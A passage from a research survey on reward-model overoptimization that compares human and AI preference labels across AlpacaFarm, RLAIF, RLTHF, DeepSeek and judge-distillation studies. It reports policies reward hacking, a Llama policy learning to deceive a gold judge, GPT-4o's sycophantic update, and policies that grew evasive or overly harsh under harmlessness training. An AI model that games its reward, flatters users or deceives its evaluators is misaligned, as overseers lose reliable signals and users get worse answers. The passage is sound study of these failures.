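No such conversion works for PPO. Dubois and colleagues don't report the KL of those runs, and step counts are a poor substitute because the penalties differed. They tuned the penalty coefficient separately and chose 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, partly because the rewards were on different scales.

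### Flipping labels on purpose

The noisy AI pool differs from the single GPT-4 prompt in two ways. It mixes 13 annotators, and a quarter of its labels are flipped. To find out which difference matters, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on all four combinations and ran best-of-n against each.

Flipping labels caused most of the effect. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with more samples, whether the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt or from the whole pool. Adding flips to the labels from the single GPT-4 prompt seemed enough to produce a decline, and the decline was strongest with both flips and the pool. Across several flip rates, the effect generally grew with the rate, and the win rate declined at 25% but not at 17.5%.

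This is the paper's most informative experiment on human and AI labels, because flipping labels adds noise without changing the annotator's biases. It suggests that the GPT-4 runs avoided overoptimization because GPT-4 was consistent, rather than because it was an AI. An AI labeler as noisy as people would presumably lose the advantage. Later experiments with gold models have adopted added noise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, for example, includes runs with 25% and 35% of labels corrupted.

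But consistent labels can't completely prevent overoptimization, because Gao and colleagues saw it clearly with a gold model whose labels were always consistent. Their proxies had at most 3 billion parameters and they took best-of-n to 60,000 samples, while AlpacaFarm's reward model had 7 billion parameters and best-of-n stopped at 1,024. The GPT-4 curve may peak under more optimization than AlpacaFarm applied.

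### GPT-4 as the judge of its own labels

Dubois and colleagues had each kind of labeler (people, GPT-4 and the AI pool) score the policies trained on its own labels. The AI pool's labels included flips for training but not for scoring. Because GPT-4 provided both the training labels and the scores for its policies, the GPT-4 curve can show reward-model error but not GPT-4's own errors.

AI labels differed from human labels often enough to allow many such errors. Dubois and colleagues compared the majority verdict of four labels from an AI annotator with the majority verdict of four people. Even for one of their best GPT-4 prompts, the two verdicts differed on about a third of the pairs. The researchers call this disagreement the annotator's bias, but part of it must be noise, since another four people might also reach a different majority.

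The AI annotators, including GPT-4, preferred the longer response about as often as people did (64% of the time versus 62%). They preferred responses containing lists less often than people did (63% versus 69%). The human curve has the same limitation, since people both labeled the pairs and judged the policies.

One of the paper's examples shows the kind of factual errors that both human and AI labelers may have missed. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting policy answered that the German people did. The policy trained on human labels gave a paragraph of history that described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor. The policy trained on the noisy AI labels wrote a longer history that included tribes called the Tubal and Jabal and a Roman city named "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear that either kind of training made the policies more accurate.

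### When people judged the policies

Dubois and colleagues did have people judge a few policies trained on AI labels. This table gives the share of comparisons with Davinci003 that each policy won:

| Source of labels | Optimization | Win rate with human raters |
|---|---|---|
| People | PPO | 55% |
| People | Best-of-16 | 51% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | PPO | 50% |
| None | Starting policy | 44% |
| 13 AI annotators, 25% of labels flipped | PPO | 43% |

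Training on GPT-4's labels improved the starting policy by 6 points, about half the improvement from human labels. The 5-point gap between the two is about twice its standard error, so it could be somewhat larger or smaller, and human labels had the advantage that the raters came from the same crowd as the labelers. Still, the best policy in the table came from human labels even though they were much noisier than GPT-4's, which does not fit the idea that less noise means a better policy.

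When PPO was run in the simulator on the noisy AI labels, the win rate rose from 36.7% to 46.8% according to the simulated judge, but human raters found the best policy from that training no better than the one it started from. Part of the rise in the GPT-4 curve, especially the later part, could also be a gain that human raters wouldn't see.

The table can't settle this because it includes only one checkpoint from each PPO run, step 40 for the noisy AI labels and step 30 for GPT-4's. People never rated the later GPT-4 checkpoints, which GPT-4 judged to be still improving. Their win rate with human judges might have kept rising past 50%, in which case the table understates what GPT-4's labels can do, or it might have peaked and fallen, as it did with human labels. GPT-4 labels have therefore been shown to avoid overoptimization only with GPT-4 as the judge.

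Dubois and colleagues' practical conclusion doesn't depend on the missing points. Noisy AI labels make a more realistic simulator because they reproduce the human pattern of overoptimization, but policies trained on them are worse. Someone who wants to deploy a policy trained on AI labels should therefore use a single consistent annotator.

AlpacaFarm also notes that its method assumes an AI labeler much more powerful than the policy. GPT-4 was far more powerful than LLaMA 7B in 2023, but a developer training a state-of-the-art model has no such labeler.

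### How random errors could make the curve fall

In the toy model from the theory section, noisy labels can make a reward model overvalue length, because length is easier to learn than quality. So flipping labels at random could produce a decline in gold reward.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied how noisy labels affect a reward model by corrupting human labels. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

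Accuracy on the test pairs changed little until many of the labels were swapped. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell by 17.4 points, to chance, with 50% swapped, where the labels carry no information. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that reward models' accuracy held up until 30–40% of labels were wrong.

With 30% of the labels swapped, the reward model reversed the clean model's ranking on about 20% of test pairs. Roughly 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 4.5 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not know how much the ranking had changed. Two clean models trained with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps didn't cause every reversal.

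Accuracy on human labels is also a poor way to compare labelers because it favors reward models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues found that these models were more accurate than those trained on AI labels, by 79.3% to 74.2% on summaries and 76.0% to 67.8% on helpful dialogue. They point out that this is expected, since the test labels come from the same source as the human training labels. The policies trained with the two kinds of reward model did about equally well on both tasks.

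Wu puts more weight on the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. In the smaller model, this gap halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and in the larger one when 33% were. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse reward model, because random swaps move even a perfect reward model's scores closer together without changing their order. On close comparisons, a perfect model's gap would halve with 25% of the labels swapped.

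More worryingly, the scores tracked response length more closely as more labels were swapped. The correlation between the two was 0.16 in the clean reward model, 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%, which fits the toy model.

Wu highlights a larger rise, from 0.16 to 0.39 when 50% of the labels are swapped, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation, which depends on the size of the scores, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which uses only their order. The Pearson correlation at 50% was 0.15, slightly lower than for the clean model. Swapping half the labels removes any preference for length from them, so the preference that remains in the ordering probably comes from the pretrained model or the training procedure. A reward model may rely on that preference when the labels provide little information.

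*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) provides more direct evidence that noisy labels can cause a decline, although it studied simulated control tasks instead of language. It compared a reward model trained on comparisons that were partly mislabeled with one trained on correct comparisons. The model trained on mislabeled comparisons was closer to the true reward on behavior like that in the training data, but further from it on the behavior that reinforcement learning went on to produce. A reward model like that would look fine on held-out pairs and then give the policy inaccurate rewards as its behavior moved away from them.

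Length alone doesn't explain AlpacaFarm's human curves. Under best-of-n, responses got longer as the win rate fell, from an average of 565 characters at n = 16 to 680 at n = 128. Under PPO they got shorter, from 683 characters at step 40 to 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200, so the policy wasn't exploiting a preference for ever longer answers late in training.

### Noise matters more when labels are scarce

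Wu also ran best-of-n with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, using the clean reward model as the gold. At n = 64 (about 3.2 nats), selecting with the clean proxy raised the gold reward by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was effectively zero at 50%. Every proxy's own score kept rising with n, even for the proxy trained on uninformative labels.

In Wu, the gap between proxy and gold grows, but the gold reward doesn't rise and then fall. Wu reports no corruption level at which selection pushed the gold reward below its starting value, whereas in AlpacaFarm flipping 25% of the labels was enough to turn the curve down. The range of n probably doesn't explain the difference, since AlpacaFarm's human-labeled curve had already peaked at around n = 16. Wu's gold reward came from a model trained on the same dataset as the proxies, so it may share their weaknesses, including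 the bias toward longer responses, and fail to show a decline that another judge would detect.

The amount of data may matter even more. If the better response in a pair would win 60% of comparisons, it wins 55% after a quarter of the labels are flipped. That halves its lead over chance, and detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many labels. By this rough estimate, AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labels, with a quarter flipped, were about as informative as 2,500 unflipped ones. That is close to the threshold of 2,000 below which Gao's reward models were barely better than chance. Wu's 160,800 labels, with 30% swapped, were still about as informative as 26,000 unswapped ones.

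If this is right, AlpacaFarm's human labels led to early overoptimization partly because there were so few of them. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) fits this explanation. It reports a reinforcement learning run on HH-RLHF, the human-labeled dataset that Wu used, in which the learned reward and the win rate against the reference policy rose together throughout the range tested. The run may have ended before reaching a peak, but it shows that human labels don't always lead to an early decline. In the same experiments, a policy trained with DPO peaked and then declined, even while its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving.

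*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* provides some evidence against relying on a larger number of labels. In its control tasks, adding comparisons appeared to make the learned reward worse when some were mislabeled. Nobody has repeated AlpacaFarm's comparison with, say, 100,000 human labels, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's advantage would remain.

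### Flips are a crude model of human error

AlpacaFarm flips the label on every pair with the same probability, but people's mistakes are probably less uniform. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noise in public preference datasets regardless of where the labels come from, and argues that this noise is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts.

It's disputed whether this makes the noise more harmful. Wu corrupted 30% of the labels by swapping either the pairs that were easiest to tell apart or the hardest ones. Swapping the easy pairs left the reward model largely intact, while swapping the hard ones nearly destroyed its signal. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close calls. If so, AlpacaFarm's uniform flips understate the harm that human errors do.

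In contrast, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested three types of noise on two tasks and found that the error rate mattered but the type of noise made no significant difference. Below a 30% error rate, each additional 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. These results are for finished policies, so they don't show whether noise makes gold reward peak earlier, but they suggest that the usual noise in human labels leaves a lot of useful signal.

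### Other comparisons of human and AI labels

*Constitutional AI* (2022) comes closest to providing a second set of matched curves. Its 52-billion-parameter policies all learned helpfulness from human labels, but some learned harmlessness from human labels and others from AI labels. Crowdworkers then compared snapshots of the policies from different stages of training.

Crowdworkers' harmlessness ratings for the policy trained entirely on human labels declined late in training. The policies trained on AI labels ended with significantly better ratings. This appears to agree with AlpacaFarm, and here people judged both kinds of policy.

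But the decline probably has little to do with noise. The people who labeled the training pairs had picked the more harmless response, which was often a refusal to engage. The researchers told later raters to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. They suspect that the human-labeled policy kept getting more evasive, because its reward model favored evasion, and so scored lower under the new instructions. The AI labels avoided this problem because the researchers could rewrite the AI labelers' instructions. The two kinds of policy also started from different models and learned from different pairs, and the horizontal axis shows the number of training sequences, not KL.

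The policies trained with AI labels also overoptimized when trained too much. They became overly harsh or added stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to hostile prompts.

When the AI labeler reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Squeezing the probabilities into the range from 40% to 60% worked better. This is compatible with AlpacaFarm's finding that a consistent labeler was an advantage, because squeezing a label, unlike flipping it, doesn't change which response it favors. Squeezed labels shrink the reward without adding errors, so they act more like a stronger KL penalty than like noise.

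A non-exhaustive search of the literature up to December 2026 found no later study in which people and an AI label the same pairs and the researchers then vary the amount of optimization. Most of the recent work on overoptimization that uses AlpacaFarm's data does not use human judgments. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, a gold model labels the pairs and scores the policies, as in Gao and colleagues' work. GPT-4.1 Nano is the gold model for the larger policies.

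## Human ratings of models trained on AI feedback

Most comparisons of human and AI labels don't measure how people's ratings change as optimization increases. Researchers train one policy on each kind of label, stop when the policies look good, and have people compare the results. In the best-known comparison, Lee and colleagues found that people liked the two policies' summaries and helpful answers about equally, and that the policy trained on AI labels gave harmless answers more often. AI labels can therefore produce a policy that people rate as highly as one trained on human labels. But ratings at a single stopping point can't show how much more optimization either policy could have undergone before it got worse.

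### A tie on two tasks and a win for AI labels on the third

Lee and colleagues started with public human comparisons of about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, and over 40,000 pairs of replies each for helpfulness and harmlessness. They had PaLM 2 L label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then optimized a PaLM 2 XS policy against each with the same algorithm and KL penalty coefficient.

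For summaries and helpfulness, raters saw the responses side by side and ranked them without ties. For harmlessness, they judged each response separately, because many responses were equally safe. Three people rated each item.

| Task and measure | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels beat starting model | 73% | 61% |
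| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: human labels beat starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The adjusted figures estimate what the raters would have chosen if the responses had been equally long. Both trained policies wrote summaries of a little over 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model, and the adjustment removes more than half of their advantage on summaries. The reduction is similar for both policies, so they remain tied.

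The small differences in the table mean little. Lee and colleagues trained and rated some of these policies more than once for different experiments, and the results varied. The same recipe for AI-labeled summaries beat the starting model 71% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. For human labels, the length-adjusted figure was 61% in one experiment and 67% in another. With this much variation, a real gap of 2 or 3 points between human and AI labels could easily go unnoticed.

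Changing the AI labeler's prompt made a bigger difference than switching between human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues trained one summarization policy on labels from a short prompt and another on labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning first. The detailed prompt's labels agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% versus 76.1%), and raters preferred the policy trained on them 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. Yet the detailed prompt's reward model was less accurate on held-out human comparisons (74.2% versus 77.9%), so choosing the more accurate reward model would have produced the policy raters liked less.

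In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, raters preferred the policy trained on human labels, perhaps because the raters came from the same crowd as the labelers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the human labels came from annotators who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the raters were presumably different people with somewhat different habits. That would have removed much of the advantage that human labels may have had in AlpacaFarm.

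The result for harmlessness is more surprising, because the AI-labeled reward model was again slightly worse at predicting human choices (69.7% versus 72.1%). The result also agrees with the crowdworkers' ratings in *Constitutional AI*, but the two aren't independent. Both studies used human harmlessness labels from the same Anthropic project, whose labelers often rewarded evasive answers, so a fault in those labels could have made the human-labeled policy worse in both.

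A harmless rate also doesn't measure helpfulness. Anthropic's researchers point out that an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but useless. Lee and colleagues didn't have raters judge how helpful the harmless answers were, so the 88% could reflect better judgment, more caution, or both.

### What one point on a curve can show

Suppose two gold reward curves are parabolas in √KL that start at zero and peak at 1.0, the human-labeled curve at 16 nats and the AI-labeled curve at 4 nats. If a researcher stops each run at its own peak, raters will see two equally good policies. If the researcher runs both to 16 nats, the human-labeled policy will be at its best and the AI-labeled policy will be no better than the starting model. A tie between finished policies therefore doesn't show that the two curves are the same.

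Lee and colleagues chose a stopping point for each run separately. From each run, they picked four checkpoints with high proxy rewards on validation prompts. An off-the-shelf language model compared each checkpoint's responses with the starting model's, and the researchers read about a dozen examples themselves. They kept the checkpoint that did best on both checks. This is a sensible way to get a good policy, but if one run had peaked much earlier than the other, the procedure would have partly hidden the difference.

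The AI judge may also have chosen checkpoints less well for one run than for the other. If it shared the AI labeler's preferences, it could have missed the point where people would start to dislike the policy trained on AI labels, and chosen a checkpoint that was too late. The tie would then understate how well training on AI labels can work.

Using the same penalty coefficient doesn't guarantee that the two policies end up equally far from the starting model either. For the ideal tilt in the theory section, the KL divergence at a fixed penalty grows with the square of the spread of the proxy scores, so a reward model whose scores are 1.5 times as spread out would produce 2.25 times the KL divergence. Lee and colleagues don't report the KL divergence of the policies that people rated, so the distances could have been quite different.

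The human ratings put a lower limit on the peak of the AI-labeled curve, because the peak is at least as high as any other point on the curve. For summaries, the best policy available from the AI-labeled reward model must beat the starting model at least about 71% of the time. This is evidence against the claim that AI labels lower the peak by much, at least for a small policy on these tasks. The four candidate checkpoints also all had high proxy rewards, and none would have done so well if high proxy reward had already ruined the AI-labeled policy. But the KL penalty may have kept both policies too close to the starting model to show whether further optimization would ruin them.

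Summaries from both kinds of policy often ended in extra periods or spaces, which Lee and colleagues thought might be reward hacking. They removed these symbols automatically before the human evaluation so that raters could focus on the content. The win rates therefore don't reflect this flaw.

The policies may also have had different faults that canceled out in the average. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the human-labeled policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, while the AI-labeled policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Raters then scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy had written them, and the differences between the policies weren't statistically significant.

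Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, of preferences from Stanford, but after they corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels meaningfully improved the policy. The published comparison covers only the tasks on which both kinds of label worked, so its results may not generalize to other tasks.

### Mixing human and AI labels

If AI labels are wrong mainly on certain pairs, people could label only those pairs. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o as the AI labeler on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and the Reddit summaries.

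Xu and colleagues look for labels that a reward model has trouble learning. GPT-4o labels every pair, and they train a reward model on the labels. They then check how strongly the trained model agrees with each label. If it strongly contradicts a label, the label is probably wrong, and they flip it. If it disagrees less strongly or its confidence is low, they ask for a human label. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, and repeat the process. The final reward model relabels the whole dataset, and they train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on the result with DPO.

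Nobody labeled or rated anything new for this experiment. The "human" labels came from the existing datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the policies. Xu and colleagues chose a judge from outside the GPT family because language models tend to favor text from their own family. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model:

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
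| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a random 6–7% of pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for a targeted 6–7% of pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human, corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Xu and colleagues use corrected human labels as their baseline, and on HH-RLHF these beat the GPT-4o labels by 6.5 points. Most of that lead comes from the correction. They trained a reward model on the original human labels, then flipped every label that didn't match the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in the summaries. With the original labels, the lead shrinks to 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on summaries. Sampling error alone could produce either gap, since each dataset has only about 4,000 test prompts. The experiment's results are therefore closer to the tie that Lee and colleagues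 found than a 6.5-point lead would be.

The results may also vary by a few points from one training run to another. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o disagreed with the corrected human labels on about a quarter of the pairs. Replacing a random 6% of its labels with human ones would therefore change only about 1.5% of all the labels, yet the win rate rose by 3.3 points. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole increase.

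Targeting did better than every other option on both datasets, which fits the distinction between reward-model error and labeler error. A reward model can find labels that contradict the labeler's usual pattern, as random mistakes do. If GPT-4o had a consistent bias, the reward model would learn it and fail to flag the biased labels. In this method, only the human labels in each round can correct such a bias. When Xu and colleagues left them out, the reward model's accuracy stayed around 75% through five rounds.

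Pooling human and AI labels doesn't seem to help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on all the human and AI labels for the Reddit summaries, and the policy trained with it beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues also report results for each policy at only one point, after four passes through the data. Rafailov and colleagues found that a policy trained with DPO often peaks a quarter of the way through the first pass when the penalty is weak. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels for HH-RLHF, which had a win rate of 49.2%, may never have improved on the starting model or may have improved and then declined. Evaluating a few earlier checkpoints would have shown which happened.

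### Reports from developers

Companies that train large models rarely publish controlled comparisons of human and AI labels, but some describe what went wrong when they optimized against AI labels for too long.

*Constitutional AI* describes an early example of overtraining, in which policies gave harsh replies and used stock phrases. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly said no and explained why, then assured the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Anthropic's researchers noticed the problem by reading responses and don't say when in training it began or how often it occurred.

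Human raters could easily miss this kind of failure. Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons among 24 snapshots of Anthropic's policies, but each comparison involved one conversation. A reassuring phrase that may sound kind the first time becomes a fault when the policy uses it in most of its answers to hostile prompts. A rater who sees one pair of answers at a time can't detect that repetition.

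The researchers tried changing the labels instead of stopping training sooner. They rewrote some of the AI labeler's principles to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers, which seemed to help. They also drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single principle. They judged the effect on the policies by reading responses, so it's unclear how much further the policies could be trained before the stock phrases returned.

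*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is more specific. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, mainly with automatic checks of answers to mathematics and programming problems. For general helpfulness, it used standard RLAIF, with a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs that its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had labeled.

DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair four times, with the responses in random order, then averaged the verdicts and discarded pairs without a clear winner. This should have reduced noise and position bias. DeepSeek also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses similar across the dataset, which should have given the reward model less reason to favor longer responses.

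The policy still learned to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of R1's training. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training.

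The reward model in DeepSeek's plot scored helpfulness on general questions, whereas Codeforces tests programming, so the two lines aren't a proxy and a gold reward for the same thing. If the policy had become more helpful in conversation and worse at programming, the plot would look the same, even with a perfect reward model. DeepSeek doesn't report ratings of the policy's general answers at different steps, which would have distinguished this explanation from overoptimization. It also doesn't show a run with human labels, in which performance might have declined just as soon.

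The KL divergence is missing too, and DeepSeek's training method would make it harder to interpret. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, and apparently in the final one, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited only the policy's recent movement, not its total movement since the start.

In January 2025, the finished R1 model tied for first place in the Chatbot Arena ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. The site ranks models by having users vote between anonymous ones. But R1 had also learned from automatic checks and about 800,000 worked examples, so its ranking shows only that people can like a model that has had a little training on AI labels.

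### Models that judge themselves

Some developers now use a model's own judgments as its reward. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on its own judgments of answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgment. Taking the majority of six votes raised V3's score on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better response, from 87.0 to 89.6.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) summarize the later systems in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. DeepSeek-V4 uses the policy itself as the judge, guided by a written rubric, instead of a separate reward model that outputs a single number. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own responses against rubrics. For Kimi K3, an agentic judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, none of the developers reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated,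 meaning that responses it rates as 80% likely to be good are good about 80% of the time.

Self-judging also makes overoptimization harder to plot. If the reward is the share of contests that a response wins against the policy's other responses, the average reward is always 50%, so the proxy line stays flat however much the policy changes. To get a line that can rise, the developer has to compare responses from different stages of training, as Raychev and colleagues did with their Elo ratings. If the judge changes along with the policy, the developer also has to choose which version of the judge to use for these comparisons.

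Comparisons between finished products don't isolate the effect of the reward. For instance, an appendix to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 66% of 527 report-writing tasks in Chinese, but the two models differ in almost everything.

A controlled experiment would change only the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this on a much smaller scale, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several different rewards. Accuracy rose by 4.65 points with an AI judge's reward, by about the same amount with the answer key, and by 0.65 points with random rewards. Since accuracy rose so little with random rewards, most of the gain with the judge came from its verdicts and not just from the additional training. A developer could test the effect of AI labels in the same way by adding a run with human labels.

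### When users supplied the signal

Human feedback can fail in a similar way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI explained that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

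This looks like label bias, with people as the labelers. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Those users probably had the same weakness for flattery as the users whose ratings had shaped the reward, so their approval couldn't reveal the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable user tests and released it.

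The episode doesn't show that human labels cause overoptimization sooner than AI labels do. OpenAI changed several things at once, and a user's thumbs-up is a different kind of label from a paid annotator's careful comparison of two answers. OpenAI also didn't publish the KL divergence or a gold curve for the update, or a version trained on AI ratings of the same conversations.

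## AI-trained judges checked by a stronger judge

Most researchers get a full gold curve without human raters by using an AI judge stronger than the one that supplies the proxy reward. This method misses any errors that the two judges share. In one large experiment, a policy learned to produce outputs that both judges wrongly scored highly, which raised the gold curve.

### Small judges that imitate a large one

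*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Yixin Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, adapts Gao's design to AI judges. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote out its reasoning before scoring each response from 0 to 9, across a wide range of prompts. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were then trained on about 164,000 examples to predict these scores.

Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while the others, which had at most 8 billion parameters, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers first trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, then used reinforcement learning to reward scores close to the gold judge's. The reinforcement learning mostly stopped the judges from producing malformed or endless output.

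The judges then supplied the reward for three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, which took about 120 hours. With a reasoning judge, half of the 64 GPUs ran only the judge. The gold judge periodically scored the policies on 1,000 held-out examples.

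As in Gao's experiments, the labeler is also the gold judge, so the gold curve can't reveal the labeler's own errors.

### Judges that answer immediately

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Most reached the maximum proxy score of 9. Larger judges generally raised the peak in gold reward and delayed its fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. The horizontal axis shows training steps instead of KL, so the delay may only mean that the policy changes more slowly with larger judges.

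Yixin Liu and colleagues tried two remedies for overoptimization with the 14-billion-parameter judge. They added a KL penalty to the Llama policy's training, at four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1, but the gold reward fell in the same way each time. This agrees with Gao's finding that a penalty brings no more gold reward than stopping early. Liu's team also had the gold judge write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each prompt. The smaller judge received these rubrics both during its own training and when scoring policies, but the policies still overoptimized.

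### A gold curve that rose for the wrong reason

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, the gold reward rose along with the proxy reward, slowly at first and then sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps. The plot alone would suggest that these judges had solved the problem.

The researchers then read the outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. The policy had learned a strategy for deceiving the gold judge into giving high scores, and it used this strategy consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge's instructions already called for very low scores for responses crafted to win high ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still failed to detect it.

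The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compared the policy's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%, but 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with o3 on both. It had also learned to deceive the judge. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

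A rising gold curve is therefore evidence of improvement only while the policy has not learned to fool the gold judge. Nobody optimized the policy against gpt-oss-120b directly, but the small judges were trained on its reasoning and probably picked up its weaknesses too. A non-reasoning judge makes errors that gpt-oss-120b does not share, and the gold score falls when a policy exploits them. A judge that closely imitates gpt-oss-120b makes fewer such errors, so a larger share of the errors left to exploit are ones the two judges have in common. Reducing reward-model error can in this way push the policy towards exploiting labeler error, which raises the gold curve instead of lowering it.

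An experiment that stopped at 600 steps would have shown a modest, steady gain with the reasoning judges and no sign of what came later.

These results seem to contradict those of Raychev and colleagues, who found that policies trained by reasoning judges reached lower gold peaks. But their gold judge answered immediately, whereas gpt-oss-120b reasons first. In both experiments, policies got higher gold rewards when the training judge matched the gold judge in whether it reasoned before answering. This may be a coincidence, since the experiments differ in many other ways, but it would be expected if exploits transfer most easily between similar judges.

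### Agreement on fixed data says little about the curve

Before training any policies, Yixin Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They also trained some reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, without teaching them to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, and others on shorter reasoning.

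| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, imitated long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, imitated medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 8B, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, imitated long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning without imitation | 85.1 | Fell |
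| 8B, imitated short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |

The gold reward fell with the judge that had the highest agreement with the gold judge, while the 4-billion-parameter judge that led to a rise had lower agreement than several that didn't. Imitating the gold judge's long reasoning is a much better predictor than agreement of whether the gold reward rises or falls. Size also matters. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained to reason, the gold reward still declined, but less severely and from a higher peak than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

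Larger differences between judges are more informative. In Wang's experiments, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally fooled less. But three judges of similar size show that the relationship is loose. Against the same 0.5-billion-parameter policy, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B ranked right answers above wrong ones 89%, 84% and 83% of the time before training. After training, they scored 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 on Wang's scale, where 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer.

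### Blind spots that judges share

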